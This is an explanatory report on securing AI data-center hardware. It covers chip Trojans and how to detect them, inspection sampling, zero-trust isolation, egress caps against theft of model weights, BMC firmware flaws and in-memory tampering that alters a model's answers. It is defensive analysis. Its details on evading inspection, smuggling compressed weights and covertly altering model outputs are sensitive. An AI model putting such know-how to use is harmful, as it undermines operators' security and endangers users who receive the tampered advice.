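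Becker's main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which computers use to make secret keys. The generator encrypts a store of random bits to produce its output. Becker's team showed that an attacker could fix most of those bits at known values, and the encrypted output would still look random. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, the attacker could cut the strength of a random number from 128 bits to any lower level, and the generator would still pass its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests. At 32 bits, an ordinary computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion possible values.

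The team thought this Trojan would escape detailed optical inspection and comparison with a known-good chip. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope would reveal it. The microscope's beam charges the chip's surface, and areas with different dopants appear lighter or darker, an effect called passive voltage contrast. They demonstrated this on a purpose-made chip whose maker had used dopants in the same way to hide the circuit from copyists.

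So a laboratory can see dopant Trojans, but only with the right method. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant images of a whole die to be costly and difficult to get. The equipment is improving, however. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a machine that both removes layers and takes the pictures, so that air doesn't contaminate the sample between the two steps.

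The same effect can also reveal data stored in a chip. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, used it to read a type of permanent memory that manufacturers had marketed as highly secure. An inspector could use such techniques to check what a factory wrote into a chip, as Baker and colleagues propose for start-up code. But a laboratory that can do this can also read secret keys, so the chips it examines should never go back into service.

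In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a Trojan called A2 that is about as small as a single logic cell. It draws a little electric charge from a nearby wire each time the signal on that wire changes. If a program makes the wire switch fast enough for long enough, the stored charge flips a bit that gives the program full control of the processor. Otherwise the charge leaks away, so ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger the Trojan. The team had a chip manufactured with A2 inside, and the Trojan worked.

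The analog Trojan A2 needs a free spot on the chip and a connection to the wire it attacks. *T-TER* (2019) proposes that designers surround critical wires with other wires, so that attaching anything to them visibly disturbs the layout. Baker and colleagues also think removing the layers from a limited area might expose analog Trojans. Both methods require the inspector to know which area to examine, and only the designer can identify it with confidence.

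### Three-nanometer chips and stacked memory

Preparing the newest chips for a Trojan search is difficult. Removing the layers of a whole chip evenly is a recognized problem at 10 nanometers and below because the layers are so thin, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025). Starting from the back helps because it exposes the transistors first. In its guidance, the NSA prefers that laboratories image every layer, but accepts the lowest few where the state of the art does not permit more. It tells programs to ask for advice when even those layers cannot be imaged.

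X-rays could in theory avoid the grinding and etching. In a technique called ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam scans many overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs the structure from the scattered rays. In 2017 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used it to image the wiring of an Intel processor in three dimensions, with details down to about 15 nanometers. In 2024 researchers there reached 4 nanometers. That is sharp enough for modern wiring, but they had to cut out pieces of the chip only a few thousandths of a millimeter across. The method also needs a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, so an AI company cannot use it where its hardware is delivered.

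Memory adds many more dies to inspect. Besides its two processor dies, NVIDIA's Rubin has eight stacks of memory. Each stack typically has a dozen memory dies on top of a base die, which brings the total to more than a hundred dies in one package. The NSA says inspectors should examine every die in a multi-die package and take special care with the connections between dies. Nobody appears to have published such an examination of a current accelerator. The base dies deserve attention first because they contain logic and all the data, including model weights, passes through them.

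AI may eventually make the analysis cheaper. Puschner's team hoped machine learning would find the changes the team had missed, though Dorschel and colleagues found them with ordinary statistics. Language models already help to check designs before manufacture. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents examined one block of an accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public. The agents wrote 31 test requests, and the block passed 30 of them on to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. The researchers warn that another part of a complete chip may do this check. The approach needs the design's source code, so it would suit NVIDIA or a reviewer working with the company. It does not check whether the foundry built the chip as designed.

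### Why few buyers have a trusted reference

All of these comparisons need a reference, which can be the design file or a "golden" sample. A golden sample is a chip or board that the inspector has good reason to believe is clean.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran two main research programs in this area. TRUST, which began in 2007, looked for ways to show that a finished chip matched its design. IRIS, a later program, was for buyers who have little information about a chip's design and must work out what the chip does by examining it. An AI company that buys accelerators is in the same position as these buyers.

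The NSA accepts a golden chip, the reference against which others are compared, if it comes straight from the maker and not through a distributor. Comparison with such a chip works well against swaps and additions further down the supply chain. It fails if someone altered the foundry's masks, because the golden chip then has the same Trojan as the others. Even with a Trojan-free reference, normal variations in manufacturing and imaging complicate the comparison. The earliest method simply subtracted one image from the other, and a later review in Electronic Device Failure Analysis criticized it for ignoring these variations.

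The design file is the better reference because a foundry's changes can't affect the designer's own copy. But Puschner's team assumed that the design was clean. If an insider at the design company added the Trojan, the chip will match the file and the comparison will miss it. The Pentagon's 2023 review rated design as one of the riskiest stages.

NVIDIA is also unlikely to give its layouts to customers or foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may limit the harm of sharing them. This will do little to reassure a company about to release its next generation of chips. It might still agree to do the comparison in its own laboratory while an independent assessor watches, or to give an outside laboratory only the layout of the security circuits.

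Boards are much easier to inspect than chips. A server maker can supply photographs, X-ray images and a list of permitted substitutes without revealing much that a competitor couldn't learn by buying one of its servers. A license could require these with every delivery, and this seems the most useful requirement it could include for physical inspection.

### Inspecting a sample of 100,000 accelerators

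Since the most revealing methods destroy the chip, an operator can only use them on a sample. How large it must be depends mostly on how many chips the attacker altered. If a delivery contains N chips, of which K are altered, and the laboratory inspects n at random and recognizes an altered chip with probability d, then

chance of missing every altered chip ≈ (1 − d × n/N)<sup>K</sup>

If 1,000 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000 have been altered, and the operator inspects 300 at random with perfect detection, the chance of missing every altered one is (1 − 0.003)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 5 percent. The operator has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The table shows how many inspections give the same confidence in other cases.

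| Altered chips | Perfect detection | Laboratory recognizes 90% | Laboratory recognizes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | about 300 | about 330 | about 600 |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 2,950 | about 3,280 | about 5,900 |
| 10 (0.01%) | about 25,900 | about 28,800 | about 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | impossible | impossible |

A laboratory that recognizes half of the altered chips it inspects has to inspect about twice as many chips as one that recognizes them all. If only one chip in the delivery is altered, the laboratory can't reach a 95 percent chance of detection even by destroying every chip. The blue team's detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nanometers was also one half.

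The formula assumes that each altered chip gives the laboratory an independent chance of finding the alteration, which is often wrong. If the attacker swapped two cells that look alike, every altered chip will look normal, d will be close to zero, and examining a thousand chips will be no better than examining one. Money may then be better spent on a second imaging method than on more chips.

If someone alters a set of masks to add a Trojan, every chip printed from them has it, so a laboratory that can recognize the Trojan needs to examine only one chip. This fits the NSA's rule for its most critical systems, which calls for removing all the layers of a single part and running cheaper checks on a larger sample. An accelerator buyer could likewise examine one chip from each set of masks, provided the foundry reveals which chips came from which set.

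Baker and colleagues propose to delayer and scan a random sample of AI chips so that rival states could check each other's hardware. To speed this up, a laboratory could remove a different number of layers from each of many copies of the chip, so that microscopes can image all the layers at once. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the laboratory would need several copies for each layer to remove noise, so a full scan could destroy hundreds of accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The laboratory could also save time by using machines with many electron beams, or by scanning only the security circuits. Baker and colleagues rate the whole approach as technically ambitious. Scanning only the security circuits looks the most realistic of these options, because it reduces the area to scan, the number of false alarms and the secrets that the maker has to share.

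The sample must also actually be random. The NSA worries that a corrupt employee could pick only good chips for testing, or that a corrupt laboratory could throw the samples away and send back pictures of a clean chip. Its guidance suggests that a machine choose the samples and that independent people confirm the same parts reach the laboratory. The laboratory should return what is left of them. A program can also use two laboratories, or secretly include known bad parts and see whether the laboratory reports them. Few operators could obtain a doctored accelerator for this, but they could use the red team's method and have the chip's designer change a few cells in the reference file. An honest laboratory should then report mismatches in exactly those places.

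Random sampling deters attackers from altering chips in bulk. With 300 inspections and a capable laboratory, an attacker who altered 1,000 accelerators would have a 95 percent chance of being caught, and the discovery would alert every other customer. An attacker who altered a single accelerator would have only a 0.3 percent chance of being caught. The same is true of a spy who adds one implant to one network card in a warehouse.

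To catch a targeted implant, the operator needs to check every board without damaging it. If the 100,000 accelerators arrive in 25,000 trays, and photographing and X-raying a tray takes ten minutes, ten machines running day and night would finish in less than three weeks. The images could show an extra chip on a board, but not a Trojan inside a processor. In *Supply Chain Risk in Leading-Edge Integrated Circuits*, Odell, DiLorenzo and colleagues (2021) considered the same problem for the US Army, which may have to rely on testing after delivery because advanced chips come from abroad. They thought it unlikely that such testing could fully remove the risk of an advanced, targeted attack.

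## Containing hardware that may be compromised

If testing after delivery can't rule out a targeted attack, the operator has to plan for one that gets through. Supporters of containment assume that some component in the cluster is already compromised, and they want the facility designed so that this component can do little harm. Such a design can limit the damage even from a Trojan that no laboratory would find.

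The assumption comes from network security, where people call it zero trust. Companies used to defend a network's perimeter and trust everything inside, so an intruder who got in could go almost anywhere. In a zero-trust network, every user and machine must prove its identity and gets only the access it needs for the task.

### The Pentagon's case and the industry's doubts

Relying on a trusted foundry is also a form of perimeter defense. In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, Porter (2019), then the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, called this model outdated and wanted to use data about the chips to decide how far to trust them. Performance was another reason to change, because chips improve five- to tenfold between the 130- and 10-nanometer generations and the trusted foundries could not supply the newest ones.

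Her colleague Mark Lewis said more bluntly that the trusted-foundry model "has failed" (Lopez, 2020, *DoD Adopts ‘Zero Trust’ Approach to Buying Microelectronics*). The military's small orders had given the foundries little reason to invest, and some of their chips were two generations behind. Lewis added that the biggest threats often come from people with clearances. He wanted the Pentagon to buy commercial chips, assume that none of them was safe, and validate everything before use. A month later, MeriTalk reported his warning that a buyer with only one or two trusted sources is in trouble if those sources stop production.

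Lewis was too optimistic in believing that the technology for these checks already existed. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Pentagon had missed a January 2021 deadline for the necessary security standards. The NSA had declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. In 2023 Coleman found that the method was still at the prototype stage. The method also did not cover off-the-shelf chips, which include accelerators.

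NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a white paper from the defense industry's trade association, calls zero trust unproven for hardware, with unknown costs and effectiveness. Computer networks have many spare paths and machines, so a security team can quarantine a suspicious laptop within minutes and give its user another. Hardware supply chains usually lack such substitutes, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Malicious hardware can also stay dormant until someone activates it, so months of normal operation is little evidence that it is safe. NDIA feared that a careless version of zero trust would waste money and create a false sense of security.

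Two of the paper's main authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which could have lost its trusted-foundry business, but Coleman's panel later confirmed that the method was immature. The doubts apply mainly to checking chips. Zero trust also means limiting what each part can reach, which is easier to do in an AI cluster than in most military equipment. A fighter jet's radio has to communicate with the outside world, while a cluster stays in one building with only a few cables leading out.

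### Closing the routes out of the building

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues first requires that the protected network have no outside connection, so an implant cannot use it to contact its maker. The weights stay in separate weight enclaves within that network, each inside a single facility. Staff remove or disable all wireless equipment, and shielded racks weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, which should also stop an implant with its own transmitter from getting a signal out.

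A company that sells access to its model can't isolate the model so completely, but it can divide its network into compartments. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 OpenAI rearranged its network boundaries so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a path to the internet or internal networks.

The baseboard management controllers (BMCs) need their own network, with its own switches and no route to the internet. Many servers have a separate port for this, but it provides little isolation if it connects to the same switches as everything else. Staff should reach the management network only from a few guarded workstations, and its switches should block traffic between BMCs so that an intruder who captures one can't use it to reach the others. A captured BMC could still attack its own server, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they switched off secure boot, and then send data over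 the main network. Both networks therefore need limits on outgoing traffic.

Inside the cluster, weights and training data pass between accelerators through cables and switches. The draft standard requires the accelerators to encrypt this traffic and detect any changes to it. A compromised switch would then receive only encrypted data, and if a network card altered any of that data, the receiving accelerator would detect the change. The accelerator has to do the encryption itself because the host processor could otherwise read the data before it was encrypted. These measures don't protect against a compromised accelerator, which holds the keys and works on unencrypted data.

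Traffic between an operator's buildings passes through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. Their draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

### How long one terabyte takes to leave

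Model weights are unusually large for secrets. Current models can have trillions of parameters, which take up terabytes, according to the forum post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. An operator can therefore slow the theft of weights with a hardware cap, a device that limits how fast data can leave and that no software can override.

Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte, enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. That is 8 trillion bits. If the cap lets out one megabit (a million bits) per second, then

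time to leave = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days. At ten megabits per second, it is about nine days. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The thief has the whole connection, day and night. A thief who could use only a tenth of it, by hiding the weights among legitimate output, would need two and a half years at the lower rate.
- The thief needs the complete model and sends it uncompressed.
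- There is no other way out, such as a second cable, a radio or a drive in someone's pocket.
- The device that enforces the cap is itself sound.

The assumption about compression is the weakest of these. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink model weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, because they can repair the model afterwards with extra training. The main experiment used a small model, but the results suggest that larger ones may compress even better.

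| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte, uncompressed | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |

The delay helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. If p is 1 percent, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds 39 percent of the time, and one who needs six days succeeds 94 percent. An operator should therefore set the cap on the assumption that the thief will compress the weights, and work hard on detection.

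A lower cap allows less legitimate work. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, one megabit per second is enough for roughly 360,000 users, assuming they spread their requests evenly and want no images or video. This is plenty for a company's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the answers. They have not yet set specific limits.

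In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes limiting the total amount of data sent out as well as the speed. If a model sends out less data in its lifetime than its weights contain, a thief can't get the weights out over the network. To leave room under the limit for answers to real users, a weaker model outside the enclave could predict most of each answer, so that the enclave would send only the corrections. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

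Thieves might also hide weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check whether the claimed model produced each answer, which limits how much stolen data the answers can contain.

AI companies have begun to use such caps. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the systems that hold its models' weights. It expected to lower the limits over time until thieves would find it very difficult to take the weights without being noticed first, even if they had already compromised much of its network.

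The device that enforces the cap could also be compromised. Greenblatt suggests splitting the outgoing optical signal and sending copies to several independent monitors, some made with entirely different manufacturing processes. These monitors can be very simple, since they only have to count data. An operator can't take apart 100,000 accelerators, but it could buy a few spare monitors and have a laboratory examine them down to the transistors. This is the best argument for a cap, because protecting the weights then depends much less on hardware that nobody can fully inspect.

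### What a bad component can still do

A cap on outbound bandwidth protects only large files. At one megabit per second, an intruder could copy out 100 megabytes of secret research code in 13 minutes, and an encryption key in a fraction of a second. The intruder could also use the model inside the building without copying out its weights.

A cap on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage, because sabotage does not require any data to leave. The NSA's definition of hardware assurance, as reported by Potomac Officers Club, lists degraded reliability, denial of service and functional changes as examples of what manipulation might cause, and all three could happen under a cap. A Trojan could spoil a training run by introducing small arithmetic errors. It could also make the finished model's answers worse, since researchers have shown that tampering with hardware can alter a model's outputs. The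 cap would let these bad answers through like any others.

Isolation helps against a shutdown command sent over the internet. But a Trojan can also be triggered by a certain date, or by a pattern the attacker has planted in public text. The operator might bring that pattern into the building with the training data.

Saving copies of the model regularly limits how much work a shutdown destroys, although the copies are useless without working accelerators to load them onto. To catch corrupted arithmetic, the operator can repeat a sample of the calculations on other machines and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar method for checking whether a state has honestly declared its AI work. Repeating 1 percent of the work adds about 1 percent to the computing bill, but it will probably miss a Trojan that acts only once or twice. If the second machine has the same Trojan as the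 first, it may repeat the error.

### Two makers of encryptors, one maker of accelerators

Hardware from a different maker would be less likely to have the same Trojan. The draft SL5 standard applies this reasoning to the encryption devices between buildings, following an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two". Two devices encrypt the data in turn, so a spy with a backdoor into only one still can't read it.

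Suppose, for illustration, that each maker has a 5 percent chance of having a secret backdoor in its products. A spy needs both encryptors to fail, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, if the two makers fail independently. If both makers bought the same encryption chip, the second device may add no protection, so the operator should compare the two devices' bills of materials.

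Encryptors from different makers are easy to combine because they do a standard job and data can pass through them one after another. Accelerators work side by side, so buying half of them from a second maker would make theft of the weights more likely. Both kinds would hold the weights, and a spy would need a backdoor into only one. If each maker's accelerators have an independent 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one maker's do is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or nearly 10 percent.

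The effect on shutdowns is the opposite. A cluster with two kinds of accelerator could lose one kind and keep working at reduced speed, whereas with two encryptors in series, a failure in either one can cut the connection. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to provide backups for encryptors.

Few companies make leading accelerators, and switching from one company's to another's means rewriting and retuning software. An operator also cannot mix brands within a rack that works as a single machine, as NVIDIA's does. The makers also share suppliers. TSMC makes processors for both NVIDIA and AMD, and both buy memory from the same few companies, so a Trojan introduced at a shared supplier could reach both brands. The draft standard allows for these constraints by calling for diverse suppliers only "where feasible" and for other protections where the market offers too little choice.

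It would be more realistic to use a small set of accelerators from a second maker only to repeat samples of the main cluster's calculations. These accelerators would handle the same weights, so they would need to be inside the same enclave and behind the same cap. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results would never match exactly. The operator would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful attacker could try to keep the sabotage's effects within that tolerance.

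## Which attacks have happened

How much an operator should spend on each of these measures depends on which attacks happen. People who worry most about secret implants think a license should focus on factories, shipping and X-rays. Others would spend the money on updates, firmware reviews and isolated management networks. They think attackers seldom use implants, because mistakes in ordinary firmware let them in more easily.

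Both sides can point to real cases, but the evidence ranges from official admissions to anonymous sources.

| Evidence | Hardware altered before delivery | Weak firmware |
|---|---|---|
| A government admitted it, or its own documents describe it | Exploding pagers in Lebanon (2024); NSA interception of network equipment (2010) | – |
| Investigators found it in use | Counterfeit Cisco equipment with added components | iLOBleed malware (2021); AMI MegaRAC flaw (2025) |
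| Researchers demonstrated it | Chip added to a firewall (2019) | NVIDIA's BMC exploits; EDK II flaw (2026) |
| Only anonymous sources support the main claim | Supermicro motherboards (2018 and 2021) | – |

### The Supermicro reports

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny malicious chips on Supermicro server motherboards. The story relied on 17 anonymous sources and alleged an attack on 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon, according to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018). Apple supposedly found the chips in 2015 after noticing odd network activity and firmware problems. It dropped Supermicro as a supplier the next year, for reasons it said were unrelated. If the story is true, the attack would be the closest precedent for one on an AI cluster, because Supermicro now builds AI servers.

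The companies denied it in unusually firm terms. Apple told Congress that it had investigated repeatedly and that its security tools, which constantly scan for the kind of outgoing traffic such a chip would cause, had never found any (iMore, *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*, 2018). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies (ITPro, *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*). Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said he was "befuddled" (MacRumors, *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report*, 2018). Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its products and says that neither the firm nor any customer or government agency has ever told it of a malicious chip.

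The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the story than these denials, since the companies had sales to protect and officials might have wanted to hide an investigation. Supermicro's chief executive complained that Bloomberg had never produced an affected motherboard, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract* (2018). The security expert Bruce Schneier found the attack plausible but did not believe the story. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that if someone had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. Eight years later, nobody has published a photograph, an X-ray or a sample of the chip's code.

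Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a sequel in February 2021. Hackett (2021) was skeptical of it in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*. Bloomberg described three main episodes and said that American officials had kept them quiet to learn more about China's methods. Even if the whole sequel is accurate, only one of the three, a set of FBI warnings in 2015, involved an added chip. The other two involved malicious code. The Pentagon allegedly found some in the start-up code of its servers, and an Intel server downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.

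Researchers have since shown that such an implant could work. In December 2018 the engineer Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small device on a Supermicro board could change the code that the BMC loads. A year later, Monta Elkins used equipment that cost less than $200 to add a chip smaller than a fingernail to a Cisco firewall and gain remote control of it. These demonstrations make the attack in Bloomberg's story more plausible, but they aren't evidence that it happened, and a license shouldn't be based on that story.

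### The pagers in Lebanon

States have sabotaged hardware before delivery. The NSA intercepted routers, and a catalog of its spying tools that Der Spiegel published in 2013 included a hardware implant for Dell servers. The deadliest known case came on September 17, 2024, when thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon at almost the same moment. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000.

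Most of the pagers belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, which had switched to them because Israel could track mobile phones. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under license.

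Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners after they arrived, and no alarm went off, according to a Reuters investigation published that October. The explosive was a thin sheet hidden inside the battery pack, with no metal parts that an X-ray would show. Hezbollah also noticed that the batteries drained faster than they should, but it kept handing out the pagers until hours before the attack.

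Most of the custody checks would have failed here too. Nobody broke a seal or swapped a part in transit, because the attackers controlled production. The parts would have matched the component list, and a "golden" sample from the same supplier would have contained the same explosive. An independent laboratory that took one battery apart would probably have found the explosive.

But a pager is much simpler than an AI server, and Hezbollah, which is under international sanctions, had to buy through obscure intermediaries. The pager attack is a closer parallel to buying spare parts, such as power supplies and batteries, from little-known brands than to ordering accelerators from their maker.

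### Attackers inside server firmware

Firmware attacks on ordinary servers have also happened outside the laboratory. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware it had found in the BMCs of HPE servers. The malware repeatedly wiped the servers' disks, and it survived when administrators reinstalled the operating system because it was not stored on the disks. When they tried to update the BMC's firmware, the malware blocked the update but displayed the new version number, so an inspector who checked only version numbers would have missed the infection.

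HPE said it had disclosed and patched the underlying vulnerabilities in 2017. The attackers therefore needed only servers whose owners had not installed the fix, rather than a corrupt factory worker or a secret flaw.

In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. AMI had issued a patch in March. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 because it let an attacker bypass the BMC's login and take control of the server. Several server makers build their BMC firmware on MegaRAC, so the flaw affected servers from several brands.

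CISA did not say who had used the flaw or how many servers they had attacked. Its listing is still much stronger evidence than the Supermicro reports, because the agency adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of exploitation, and anyone can examine the vulnerable code. A single entry can cover more than one attack, and it does not show that any AI cluster was attacked.

### Thousands of open doors

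AMI also supplied the firmware in NVIDIA's BMC study, which found 18 vulnerabilities and produced nine working exploits. The weaknesses came from neglect as well as programming mistakes. The firmware lacked several standard protections against memory attacks, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses, so breaking in was not difficult. It also stored the keys to its encrypted passwords next to the passwords, and it still had a password leak first identified in 2013.

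Other products have similar problems. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the network-scanning company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet and another 120,000 devices inside organizations' networks. According to Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* (2026), runZero also released a free tool that operators can use to look for vulnerable BMCs.

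The company published further details in September. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to firmware like AMI's. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user with limited privileges gain more. During the same project, the team came across a flaw in Lenovo's BMC firmware that already had a catalog number from 2024. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analyzes that flaw.

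In July, Plumb (2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that a separate count by researchers at Lava had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet with a 13-year-old flaw. If the two scans covered roughly the same machines, about two in five BMCs on the internet had that flaw.

These figures reflect carelessness across all kinds of servers. A cluster that keeps its BMCs on an isolated network, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would not appear in such a scan. But its BMCs could still have the same flaws, and an intruder who reached the management network through a contractor's laptop could exploit those flaws.

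### Eighteen years in the boot code

Firmware weaknesses can last for many years. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw dating from April 2008 in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers base the firmware that starts a computer. The flaw is in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk.

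An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine while it is booting over the network. The attack always crashes a vulnerable machine, and an attacker who knows which firmware build the machine has can run code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers did this in a laboratory and got a machine to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. The project that maintains EDK II rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

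Companies often boot servers over the network when they set them up in bulk, so a delivery of a thousand servers could be vulnerable in the weeks before the new cluster is commissioned. An isolated installation network would keep outsiders away, but it would not stop an attacker who already controlled a switch or a BMC on that network.

The maintainers published their advisory on October 22, 2026, and a fix exists, but each hardware maker has to build it into the firmware for each server model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. As of December 2, nobody had reported a real attack, although ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) mentions three public collections of exploit code.

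The flawed code had no designated maintainer after mid-2023, even though the French security company Quarkslab found nine other vulnerabilities in the same network software. Those vulnerabilities became public in January 2024.

### Changing a model's answers

In October 2026, NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium showed what an attacker could do to an AI model if they already controlled a highly privileged part of the machine below the AI software. The easiest part to target is the host computer, including its operating system and graphics drivers, according to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026).

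*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test in which researchers altered a model's weights to make it give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second test, a tampered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. According to the report, the attack took less than a minute, and a user would have noticed nothing.

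Operators usually verify a model by checking its files before loading them. Here the files were genuine, but the attack changed the model afterwards, in the running machine's memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the model an operator checked can differ from the one that is running. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that traditional security controls would not detect such a compromise.

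Earlier researchers could cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 1 percent by flipping bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 accelerator, according to Eclypsium. Any operator would notice damage this crude, but a model that gives bad advice on a single subject could pass most tests.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. An operator can test that protection before commissioning by checking that the host can't reach the accelerators' protected memory, but must then keep it on and confirm that it stays on.

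Eclypsium has a commercial interest in alarming people about this threat, because it sells a platform for verifying the hardware of AI data centers. Its product page warns customers that some equipment arrives with tampered or counterfeit parts. The company, which also discovered the exploited MegaRAC flaw, joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware experts endorsed the October findings, so there is little reason to doubt that the attack works. The findings are evidence of how much harm an intruder could do, but not of how often intruders get that far. They don't favor either side of the debate over implants, because a malicious chip or an unpatched driver could provide the access the attack requires.

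### Are implants rare, or rarely found?

Publicly reported firmware weaknesses are far more common in servers than hardware implants. Firm statistics on supply-chain attacks are scarce, even for software. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* cites a US counterintelligence count of big software supply-chain breaches, with seven reported in 2017 and four in the three years before. No comparable count of hardware implants seems to exist.

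One explanation is that implants really are rare. A spy who adds a chip to a board can't remove it later, and the victim may trace it to a particular factory. A spy who uses a firmware flaw instead can work from another country, delete the traces and blame the maker's bad programming. With so many flaws available, it makes sense for a spy service to save implants for targets it can't reach another way. Researchers also have a strong incentive to look for implants, since finding a real one in a commercial server would make them famous.

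The other explanation is that few people look for tampering. Few buyers X-ray their boards, and hardly any take chips apart. The subtitle of *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) exaggerates only somewhat in calling AI hardware "the silicon nobody is auditing". The public learned of the NSA's interceptions from a leak, and of the explosives in the pagers when they went off, not from a buyer's inspection. A company that did find an implant might also keep quiet because its lawyers or its government asked it to.

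This second argument is worth taking seriously, but it also applies to firmware. NVIDIA's researchers thought a compromised BMC could be impossible to detect, and iLOBleed was discovered partly because it destroyed data. An attacker who only copied files might still be undetected. Hidden cases therefore probably exist in both columns of the table, and there is no good reason to assume that nearly all of them are implants.

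It can also be hard to tell sabotage from negligence, and a careful saboteur would try to make one look like the other. Researchers at the security company VulnCheck found that firmware for some ZBTLink routers had apparently shipped with a backdoor. The hosts of an Eclypsium podcast could not agree on whether someone had planted it or the maker had been negligent.

Better evidence is possible. Suppose that an independent laboratory examines n server boards at random, recognizes an implant with probability d, and finds none. Then, with about 95 percent confidence,

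share of boards with implants < 3 ÷ (n × d)

With 3,000 boards and perfect detection, the limit is one board in a thousand. If the laboratory recognizes only half of all implants, the limit rises to one in 500. This works only if the laboratory publishes clean results as well as discoveries.

Random sampling across the whole market is no better at catching targeted attacks than random sampling within one delivery, so the laboratory should take its boards from equipment being shipped to likely targets, such as AI companies and defense ministries.

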